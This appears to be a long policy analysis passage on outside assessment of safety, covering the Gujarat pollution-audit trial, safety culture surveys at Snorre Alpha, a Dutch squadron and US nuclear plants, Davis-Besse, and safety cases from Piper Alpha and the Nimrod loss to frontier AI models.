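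Repeated readings make this rare evidence because they show what the auditor should have reported. Most studies of accreditation and certification cannot say how often an unsound organisation passes. Here it is possible to calculate a minimum:

share of violations passed ≥ (share reported compliant − share truly compliant) / share truly over the limit

If the colleges' readings are correct, auditors passed at least 65% of the readings that broke the limit under the old system and at least 14% under the reformed one. A report of compliance therefore multiplied the odds that a reading complied by at most 1.5 under the old system and by at most about 7 under the reformed one.

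Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading could differ from the colleges', but such differences would go in both directions and mostly cancel out. A more serious problem is that plants knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day, while the colleges arrived unannounced. Some of the gap may therefore reflect plants' preparations rather than auditors' lies. Preparation cannot explain most of the gap, because plants in the reformed system also knew the date and their gap was much smaller.

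In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reformed system. The new incentives therefore led the same firms to report more honestly, rather than simply drawing better auditors to the reformed system.

### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit report. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that ran the trial, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. However, the reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the change in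 air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the reductions, and many of them were so far over the limit that they could improve a lot and still exceed it. Biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment, against a limit of 30. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams, which would leave that average well over the limit.

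The size of the overall effect depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the control group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely significant. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine because these plants had poor records and their other samples were also bad.

The dirtiest plants faced the greatest risk of penalties if an auditor reported honestly. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the Board had been unwilling to act on them.

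Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The cost figure includes the equipment plants bought to reduce pollution but not the cost of running it.

### Which of the changes mattered

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got the whole package. Testing the parts separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would work alone. If only the fee rose, an auditor could keep the extra money without doing more work. With re-measurement alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants would still choose whom to hire. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the tests.

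The trial provides weaker evidence on the separate parts. In the first year, reports under the reformed system already showed more pollution than those under the old system, so the package had an effect before accuracy affected pay. When the bonuses began, reported pollution rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time. In the control group, auditors reported more accurately when the colleges had recently checked one of their plants, which the researchers treat as tentative evidence that re-measurement matters.

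Higher pay is unlikely to be the main explanation. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the fee was only 21,000 rupees higher. As long as no one checked, the average auditor would have made more money by taking the new fee and continuing to invent readings.

### The case for letting clients pay

Defenders of client-paid audits argue that auditors depend on their reputation, so they will not risk it for one client. They can also argue that a company shares more with an auditor it trusts, and that an auditor who stays for years learns how the company works.

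The best evidence on reputation comes from the same trial. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 audit firms that plants had chosen themselves. Some were accurate on average, while the worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations. Firms at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than firms at the 25th, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The more accurate firms' clients also faced about 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders. Cleaner plants may have hired honest auditors to show the Board that they had nothing to hide.

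The link with penalties was statistically significant, but the calculation may understate the uncertainty because there were few auditors. For the difference in audit fees, a more careful method gave a margin of error about twice as large. Even if both results are right, they show only that honest auditors could survive in this market, which doesn't mean that reputation kept the market honest. Fifteen of the 17 firms' average readings were too low, seven of them significantly so, and a plant with something to hide could still choose a lenient firm.

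Many auditors also worked as environmental consultants, which gave them another reason to please their clients. In 2010, 44% of control plants hired a consultant and paid an average of 34,000 rupees, more than the average audit fee. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance. Strobl and Xia compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

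The trial did not test the arguments about access and expertise. Measuring smoke takes a day and requires little knowledge of the company, whereas a financial auditor may need months to understand a client's books. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings. That would preserve expertise without letting the client choose the auditor, but it would also give auditors more time to grow close to the people they assess.

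Gujarat's old system was a fair example of how private assessment usually works, since hospitals pay their accreditors and factories pay for their safety certificates. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) calls it a straw man because some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small public works, such as school buildings. Those earlier schemes show only that random assignment was not new.

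### What India adopted

Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in early 2015, after the High Court approved the change, but left out the re-measurement. 3ie reports that, as of 2019, officials were still reviewing the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the readings. A former official said the Board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. Without repeated readings, auditors who invent data are less likely to be caught, and the Board has no direct way to tell whether the reform still works. The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar systems but kept rules that let plants certify their own compliance.

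A later trial in Surat relied less on auditors. It covered 344 factories that were already installing devices to measure their smoke continuously, and randomly assigned half of them to a market for pollution permits. According to J-PAL, the factories in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. Both groups had the devices, so the trial is evidence for the permit market and not for continuous monitoring by itself.

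In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules require random assignment of auditors and forbid them to check their own firm's work, but leave fees to later guidelines. They also allow companies to commission audits themselves. Mongabay-India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that experts think the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence. A designated agency must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include repeating a sample of their readings.

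The government chose the National Productivity Council, a public body, as that agency in March 2026. In June the environment minister described the audits as mandatory in *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). At about that time, the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* page still listed the application forms for auditors as "available soon".

### When nobody can repeat the reading

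A regulator could assign and pay assessors of safety culture like pollution auditors, which would probably make them less lenient. However, the auditors in Gujarat already knew how to measure pollution and mainly lacked a reason to report it honestly. An honest assessor of safety culture may still not notice that engineers have stopped raising concerns.

Checking the assessor's work is also harder. A second team could interview the same staff, but the staff would have had practice at answering the questions. If the two teams disagreed, it would be unclear whether one had been lenient or both had made reasonable judgements. English hospital inspectors often disagreed even about whether a short text concerned safety or another aspect of care. Paying assessors to agree with a second team could encourage them to write whatever they expect the other team to write.

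Some of the evidence behind a judgement about culture is easier to check than the judgement itself. At an AI developer, a second team could confirm that a safety test ran on the date in the log, or that an employee who reported a problem got a reply. A regulator could repeat a random sample of these checks and penalise assessors who got them wrong. This would at least discourage assessors from inventing evidence or skipping the work.

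Another option is to plant a problem and see whether the assessor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman that proposes paying monitors on this basis. For example, a few employees could agree with the regulator to file a safety concern without telling their managers that it is a test. The regulator would know what had happened to the concern and could compare that with the assessor's account. Missing the concern would be informative, but finding it would show only that the assessor had looked in the right place. The regulator also could not do this often before managers began to suspect that any concern might be a test.

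## Assessing safety culture directly: nuclear plants and the Snorre Alpha platform

Accident investigators often spend months examining how an organisation works, so their findings can test an assessment of its safety culture made before the accident. Such tests are rare, but one exists for Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform where staff answered a safety culture survey in 2003, the year before a serious gas blowout.

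### The survey and the blowout

The energy company Statoil, now Equinor, took over the Snorre field on 1 January 2003. On 28 November 2004 a crew was pulling pipe out of a damaged well so the company could drill a new branch from it. The movement sucked gas up from the reservoir, and the gas escaped through the seabed and rose under the platform.

Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A* reports that the gas reached 60% of the concentration at which a spark could have ignited it. Helicopters evacuated most of the 216 people on board. The remaining 35 pumped heavy mud into the well and stopped the flow the next morning. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority concluded that only chance and favourable circumstances had prevented a major accident.

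The regulator found 28 regulatory breaches, 21 of them during planning on land and seven on the platform. Staff had ignored Statoil's procedures and assessed risks poorly, and managers had not been involved enough. Statoil then carried out a deeper analysis with a university research unit. According to Equinor's summary, *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), the Snorre organisation had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions.

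Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares the 2003 survey of Snorre Alpha staff with two investigations of the blowout. The survey had given a favourable picture, but the investigators contradicted it, and some of the weaknesses they found were in areas that staff had rated well. The comparison also appeared in a 2009 article, "Safety culture assessment: a mission impossible?"

### Which account to believe

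Antonsen trusts the investigations more than the survey. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, explain that this is because investigations are more thorough and an organisation that has just had an accident badly wants to know why it happened. People filling in a routine questionnaire lack that motivation, and they may see their own workplace and behaviour more favourably than an outsider would.

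But the investigators knew there had been a blowout. A team that looks for failings after a blowout will find some, and it may find nearly as many at a platform that never had one. A fair test would need equally thorough investigations of platforms without accidents. Statoil did review other parts of the company and reported no similar weaknesses, which would suggest that Snorre was worse. Later events cast doubt on that review. In 2010 Statoil lost control of a well at another field, Gullfaks, and the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Code red* describes the Snorre findings as closely matching later ones.

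Investigators can also reason in a circle when they write about culture. *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik, 2015) examines how Norway's petroleum regulators used the term "HSE culture" (health, safety and environment). In accident reports, the regulators typically applied the term to organisations that had broken many rules, and sometimes then blamed the rule-breaking on poor culture. Such a finding adds nothing to the list of broken rules. The conclusion about unwelcome objections at Snorre is more useful because it describes something that people did.

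The survey and the investigations may also have covered different people. The survey took place on the platform, but three-quarters of the breaches arose on land. If it left out the planners onshore, it could have described the crew fairly and still missed most of what went wrong. The crew had strengths, and the regulator praised the commitment of those who stayed. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame the blowout on a culture of optimising business performance, but also note that the crew broke several safety rules to save the platform, for example by restoring the main power.

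Another possible explanation is that conditions worsened after the survey. Statoil reorganised the Snorre operation after taking it over, and its analysis found that people had not understood the changes well enough. However, the earliest breach dated from more than a year before the blowout, so at least some of the problems probably existed in the year of the survey.

A single case has limited weight even if the investigators were right about everything. Suppose a survey passes either 70% or 20% of unsound organisations, and nobody knows which. Seeing it pass one unsound organisation multiplies the odds of the 70% figure over the 20% figure by 3.5. That is a good reason for suspicion, but researchers may be more inclined to write up a striking mismatch than a survey that correctly identified problems. Snorre Alpha is strong evidence that a favourable survey can coexist with serious problems,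 but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### A second test in a helicopter squadron

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues had a chance to repeat Antonsen's comparison with a more detailed survey. In September 2013, 31 of the 76 members of a Dutch air force helicopter squadron answered 28 questions about their work. Each question offered five descriptions in random order, and respondents picked the one closest to their own experience. The descriptions matched the rungs of a "culture ladder", listed here from least to most mature: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative.

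In October a crew taxiing after a training mission hit a light post with the rotor blades. The squadron had ranked high on the survey's ladder for openness, and half the respondents had chosen a description in which sharing mistakes was standard practice. Yet the investigators found that the co-pilot had seen the light post and said nothing because it seemed far enough away. The crew also did not discuss the decision to taxi straight on.

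Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey had little predictive value, except that high scores predicted accidents, since some of the areas it rated as mature were causes of the accident. The first claim is more convincing than the second. To show that high scores predict accidents, they would need to find fewer accidents in squadrons with low scores, and they studied only one squadron. They also already knew the survey results when they matched the investigators' findings to the rungs.

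Some of the survey's answers look more accurate than the researchers allow. On rule-breaking, 63% said that crews were trusted to recognise when they should question a rule. The investigators found a crew that had departed from the rules on its own judgement, much as the survey described. The fault was in the ladder, where this freedom counted as a sign of maturity. On learning from incidents, 39% chose a description in which nothing changes afterwards, and the investigators noted that a helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier.

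The researchers' summary of the answers hid some of these warnings. They took the most common answer to each question as the squadron's culture, reasoning that culture is what most members share. But almost a third of respondents said that, in practice, people broke rules for operational advantage. An assessor who wants to prevent accidents should probably follow up an answer like that even when most respondents disagree.

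### Outside assessors at American nuclear plants

For decades, American nuclear plants have had several kinds of outside assessor at once. One is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other plants spends around two weeks at a site, watching work and interviewing people. INPO gives the plant a rating and discusses the results with the company's senior managers, but it does not publish them.

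Peer reviewers are well placed to judge daily habits, because a control-room supervisor from another plant knows which shortcuts are tempting and what a well-run shift looks like. Keeping the reviews confidential may also make staff more candid, but it prevents the public from checking whether INPO is lenient towards the companies that fund it. Those companies have some reason to want strict reviews, because an accident at one plant can damage all of them.

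The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), stations its own resident inspectors at the plants. They have offices on site and can go almost anywhere without notice. They see how a plant runs in an ordinary week, which hospital surveyors rarely see at a hospital. The NRC reassigns them after seven years at most, so that they are less likely to come to identify with the plant.

NRC inspectors assess a plant's safety culture by looking for patterns in its faults, and do not normally give the culture a score. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes how this worked under the rules of 2011. An inspector might find that someone had done maintenance without an approved work order. If the main reason seemed to be poor control of work in general, the inspector could label the finding that way. Four findings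 with the same label within 12 months made a theme, and the NRC then decided whether the plant was doing enough about it.

One of the three broad categories covered whether staff felt free to raise concerns. The NRC had no open issue in this category at any plant at the end of 2010 or the end of 2011. Yet workers could also report concerns directly to the NRC, and in 2010 the number of these reports ranged from 1 at some sites to 66 at another. Such reports can have many causes, but a site with 66 surely deserved a closer look. Fear of speaking up is hard to detect from inspection findings because it seldom causes a visible fault by itself.

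Assessors can also combine surveys with interviews. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, describes a 2010 assessment of Norway's national rail administration in which the two methods gave different results, and argues that questionnaires alone are not enough. The administration put significant effort into improvements, but when assessors returned in 2011, they judged that these efforts suffered from the same organisational weaknesses the efforts were meant to fix. An organisation that manages change badly will presumably also be bad at changing its culture, even after a correct diagnosis.

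A survey may be more useful for starting a conversation than for giving a grade. Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a nuclear plant department that appeared to have a culture problem and used a survey to help examine itself. Staff have less reason to give flattering answers in a self-examination than when a regulator will act on the score. An outside body that wants honest answers may therefore have to give up using the results to pass or fail an organization.

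### Survey scores and plant performance

For a long time there was little evidence that safety culture in nuclear plants was measurably connected with safety. An early review published by the NRC found that such evidence was easier to obtain for chemical plants. The study by Morrow and colleagues was an attempt to provide it for nuclear plants. Two of its researchers worked at the NRC and one at INPO, and both organisations had some interest in the concept proving useful.

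In the summer of 2010 the researchers sent a survey to about 100 randomly chosen people at almost every nuclear site in the country. They received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, an average of 46 per site. The 60 questions covered subjects such as management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns and the quality of training. The researchers then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011.

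The table gives the correlations for seven of these measures. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship, and −1 means there is a perfect one in which higher survey scores always go with fewer problems.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Concerns reported to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a culture-related label | −0.39* | −0.20 |
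| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

(An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.)

Across all 11 measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one. Several of the measures overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 13 independent results would be, but it is hard to attribute to chance. Morrow and colleagues describe the relationships as generally stronger in the year of the survey than in the year after, but the average correlation for the overall score was nearly the same in both years (−0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011).

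To see what such a correlation is worth to an assessor, divide the sites into halves by survey score and again by performance. If both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, then:

chance that a low-scoring site is also a poor performer = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Here r is the size of the correlation, ignoring the minus sign. For unplanned shutdowns in 2010, r is 0.37, so a site with a score in the upper half would have a 62% chance of being a better performer, compared with 50% by chance alone. Such a score would multiply the odds by 0.62 / 0.38, or about 1.6. The significant correlations for the overall score range from 0.26 to 0.45, which gives multipliers of 1.4 to 1.8. Most sites had few shutdowns, so the distributions are not really bell-shaped and these figures are only a rough guide. By these figures, a good survey score is slightly more informative than a report of compliance from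 Gujarat's old pollution audits, which multiplied the odds by at most 1.5.

The survey has another weakness as a measure of culture, which members of an organisation are supposed to share. Differences between sites were statistically significant, but the published figures imply that they accounted for only about 6% of the variation in people's overall scores. The rest was between people at the same site. Averaging 46 answers makes a site's score fairly stable, but two colleagues at one plant could give very different accounts of it, and an assessor who interviewed five people might get a misleading impression.

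The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Staff know when their plant has just had an emergency shutdown or a bad inspection, and may rate it lower in a survey as a result. The 2011 results do not rule this out, because a plant that performed badly in 2010 may simply have continued to do so. To rule it out, the researchers would have had to test whether the survey improved on a forecast based on the plant's earlier record. They state that their data cannot establish causation and that a survey is not a full assessment of culture.

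Of the questions, those about a "questioning attitude", meaning that staff promptly identify and report problems, had the strongest and most consistent link to concerns reported to the NRC. The correlation was −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. The site with 66 reports could have distorted the 2010 figure but not the 2011 one, because no site had more than 16 reports in 2011. More people seem to have gone to the NRC at plants where staff thought problems went unnoticed or unreported internally.

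Questions about personal responsibility were nearly useless by comparison, because almost everyone strongly agreed with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". The average was 6.5 out of 7. Assessors surveying an AI developer would probably learn little by asking researchers whether they care about safety, and more by asking what happened to the last problem a colleague reported.

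Worker accidents were not significantly related to the overall score in either year. A low injury rate may therefore be a poor guide to whether a plant runs its reactor safely. The workplace studies measured injuries, so this result also limits what we can learn from them about rarer and larger hazards. Research in other industries has usually found some link between survey scores and accidents, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 in the reviews that Morrow and colleagues cite. On offshore platforms, a study by Mearns and colleagues found the expected pattern, but it covered only 13 installations and the results were not significant.

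### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

The nuclear study's performance measures did not include major accidents, because there were none. The closest an American plant has come to one in recent decades was probably at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity about the size of a football. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through roughly six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the coolant, and it was not designed to withstand the pressure.

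The plant had resident inspectors and regular INPO reviews, and the NRC regarded its operator, FirstEnergy, as a good performer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have discovered the corrosion, and that its favourable view of FirstEnergy had led it to carry out fewer inspections and ask fewer questions. INPO's view of the plant before the discovery is harder to judge because its reports are confidential. Its reviewers may have missed the problem, or they may have warned managers who did too little.

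There had been signs for years. Rust clogged the filters of radiation monitors near the reactor so quickly that staff had to change them every few days instead of about once a month. Boric acid repeatedly coated the air coolers. During refuelling in April 2000, staff photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The resident inspectors knew about the filters and the coolers but did not connect them with a hole in the reactor vessel.

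Each sign had a more innocent explanation, small leaks of boric acid are common at plants of this type, and hindsight makes the pattern look clearer than it was. But staff changed a filter ten times as often as usual for months without finding out why, and an inspector could have objected to that habit without guessing where the leak was.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) names Davis-Besse among the plants that had severe safety problems because managers ignored workers or retaliated against them. The organisation has long criticised the nuclear industry's safety record, but few people would now defend Davis-Besse's culture at the time.

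The regulator also had a chance to act before the discovery. In August 2001, after cracks had turned up at other reactors, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then agreed to a compromise date in mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had made this decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

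Davis-Besse is therefore weak evidence that outsiders cannot see safety culture at all. Bad habits had left physical traces, and the inspectors had access to many of them. More access would not have fixed the inspectors' failure to work out what the traces meant, or the reluctance of officials above them to impose costs on a company they trusted.

### What the NRC changed

The NRC kept Davis-Besse shut until March 2004 and fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. It ordered plants with the same type of reactor to examine their vessel lids regularly, which dealt with the specific hazard. In 2006 it revised its oversight process to give more weight to safety culture. The revision tied the labels on inspection findings more closely to culture and allowed the NRC to ask a plant with serious problems to commission an independent assessment of its safety culture.

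This arrangement directs the closest examination of culture to plants already in trouble. It saves effort, but in 2001 it would probably have missed Davis-Besse, which had a good record. A regulator could guard against this by also assessing a few highly rated plants chosen at random.

Norway had gone further in 2001 by requiring petroleum companies to promote a sound health, safety and environment (HSE) culture, without defining the term. Bye and colleagues interviewed officials at the regulator, who had hoped that companies would examine their management and working conditions and were surprised when they concentrated on the behaviour of individual workers. When the regulator criticised companies' culture in accident reports, newspapers seized on the criticism and one company's share price fell. Trade unions took one report as an insult to their members. The regulator became much more reluctant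 to use the term in investigations, so the requirement had little force in the cases where it might have mattered most.

American oversight may become lighter. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to revise its reactor oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens. Cutting inspections could weaken the NRC's assessment of culture more than its detection of single faults, because it infers culture from repeated findings. If inspectors at a troubled plant record an average of four findings a year with the same label, and findings occur at random, the plant has a 57% chance of reaching the 2011 threshold of four in a given year. If inspectors had less time and recorded an average of three, the chance would fall to 35%, even though the plant was no safer.

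## Safety cases: the Nimrod aircraft and AI models

American nuclear inspectors look for faults and infer from them how a plant treats risk. Several British industries put more of the work on the operator, who must show that a system is safe before using it. The operator does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

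### The parts of a safety case

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides the British armed forces, describes how to build a safety case. A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that an aircraft is safe to operate and that its crews operate it safely, and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also includes an argument for why the evidence supports the claims, and it depends on assumptions about where, how and in what condition people will use the system.

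An invented example shows how the parts fit together.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A fire in this compartment will not destroy the aircraft |
| Argument | Detectors will warn the crew, and extinguishers will put the fire out before it spreads |
| Evidence | Test results for the detectors and extinguishers |
| Assumption | The compartment contains detectors and extinguishers |

The test results could be excellent and the reasoning sound, but the claim would still fail if nobody had installed the equipment.

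A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the operator. Under ordinary rules, an inspector generally has to find a breach before acting against an operator. In a safety-case regime, the operator cannot start work until it has made a convincing argument that the work is safe. The manual compares this to a trial without the presumption of innocence. The advantage is that the operator usually knows the system better than any inspector, but it also wants to conclude that the system is safe.

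### The offshore rules after Piper Alpha

Britain has required safety cases for nuclear sites since 1965, but the best-known safety case rules followed the destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, where explosions and fire killed 167 people in July 1988. Until then, the offshore industry had worked under detailed technical rules. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp explain in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made* that these rules encouraged companies to comply with each requirement and gave them little reason to study the particular dangers of their own platforms.

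Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases, and the government introduced them in 1992. Each operator had to show that it managed safety adequately and had reduced the risk of a major accident as far as reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, nobody could legally operate an installation unless the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had accepted its safety case.

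By that date HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations and refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. Acceptance therefore did not show which installations were safer. But HSE accepted many of the cases only after operators had committed to major improvements, so any benefit came from the changes operators made to win acceptance.

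### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire most likely started when fuel overflowed during the refuelling, ran back along the aircraft and touched a pipe carrying very hot air. Engineers had created this danger in stages, by fitting the pipe in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

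The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before the aircraft was lost. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined their work in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

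Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary of how the fire hazard went unaddressed. BAE Systems listed it as hazard H73 but did not assess it properly, leaving it "open" (work unfinished) and "unclassified" (no risk rating). It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards remained.

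QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading BAE Systems' reports, but it signed off the work without having read any of them. It also sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical meeting and asked no searching questions. Its signature was therefore no evidence of quality. Slides from the IET, a British engineering institution, cite the review's findings that QinetiQ's role was unclear and that it was anxious not to lose the project team's business. Gujarat's pollution auditors had a similar reason to be lenient.

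The project team then had to deal with the remaining hazards itself. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without adequate supervision, and it had not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. It rated hazard H73 "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that they had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

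### A paper exercise

Several statements that made the fire seem unlikely or survivable were false. The Military Aviation Authority's manual goes through them.

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment to detect and suppress fires protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight for extra air conditioning |
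| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

If the leak rate referred to a whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year for a leak to occur every fortnight. That is equivalent to about 3,000 aircraft flying continuously.

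The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at the Nimrods' base, RAF Kinloss, had helped write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. The full version could be accessed from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

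Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He attributed it mainly to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe a conclusion have little reason to check a statement that supports it, and preparing the safety case became a matter of filling in forms.

A long record without a disaster is weaker evidence than it seems. If an event has never happened in N hours of flying, a common rule of thumb gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence:

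highest plausible rate = 3 / N

For example, a fleet that had flown 300,000 hours without such a fire could still have a true rate of one fire per 100,000 hours. If it flew 10,000 hours a year, it would have a fire every ten years on average. The Nimrod's record was also only partly relevant, because the aircraft had aged and the permanent refuelling equipment was newer than the fleet. There had also been a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod while the project team was still working on the safety case.

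Haddon-Cave and the investigators of the Snorre Alpha blowout were both working after the event, and hindsight may have made the danger look more obvious than it was. BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage did disappear, and the source of the fuel remains uncertain. But anyone could have checked in 2004 whether the compartment had a fire extinguisher, without knowing what would happen two years later.

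### The case for keeping safety cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for reasons a system might be dangerous instead of proof that it was safe. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand. He also wanted the armed forces to write them in-house instead of paying a contractor, and to give crews and maintainers a major part in the work.

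These are sensible remedies for what went wrong with the Nimrod, but the problem was wider. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The Military Aviation Authority, which Britain set up in response to the Nimrod review, later acknowledged that safety cases were still too often just stores of evidence with no argument to connect them. If the same mistakes keep recurring across industries, bad safety cases are a predictable result of the method, and a regulator has to plan for them.

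Writing safety cases in-house also has a drawback, because organisations end up judging their own systems. The engineer Tim Kelly, whose list of common traps Haddon-Cave recommends, warns that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skill to attack it. He also warns against writing one after the design is final, because serious flaws are then so expensive to fix that the writers are tempted to explain them away.

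The best evidence on the effects of safety cases comes from the North Sea, and it is mixed. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) draws partly on outside researchers' interviews with managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the new rules had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 named Lord Cullen's report as the main influence, but the difference is small because the rules implemented that report. Managers generally supported safety cases but complained about the paperwork. One company had to write separate cases for rigs of identical design.

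The evaluation put the cost to the industry at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. HSE also estimated that the average risk to an individual worker had fallen by about 70%. However, it took the figures from a sample of the operators' own safety cases, which they were using to seek permission to operate. The Nimrod's leak rate shows that such figures can be far from the truth.

Acheampong and colleagues used a measure closer to an outcome, the number of oil and gas leaks operators reported. After allowing for the age, type, location and water depth of installations, they found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, a total fall of about 40%. Major leaks fell much more, from about 19 a year in the late 1990s to about four in 2011/12.

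The study cannot show whether safety cases caused this, because its data begin after the rules came into force and it has no comparison group. When the researchers estimated each year separately, leaks hardly changed until 2004 and then fell by about 40% within four years. The fall began more than a decade after the rules took effect, so something else may have caused it, such as a later revision of the rules or the industry's own campaigns. The downward trend was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added the oil price to their model, but oil prices rose over much of the same period, so the model may be unable to separate their effect from the trend.

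### Arguments that an AI model is safe

AI researchers took up the method in 2024, when *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommended that developers write safety cases for their next generation of models. Developers would start each safety case when they planned a training run and keep updating it after the model's release. They would also commit to not deploying later generations until the safety case had passed an internal review. The early versions would need little new material, because developers already make such arguments implicitly in their safety frameworks and in the documents they publish with each model.

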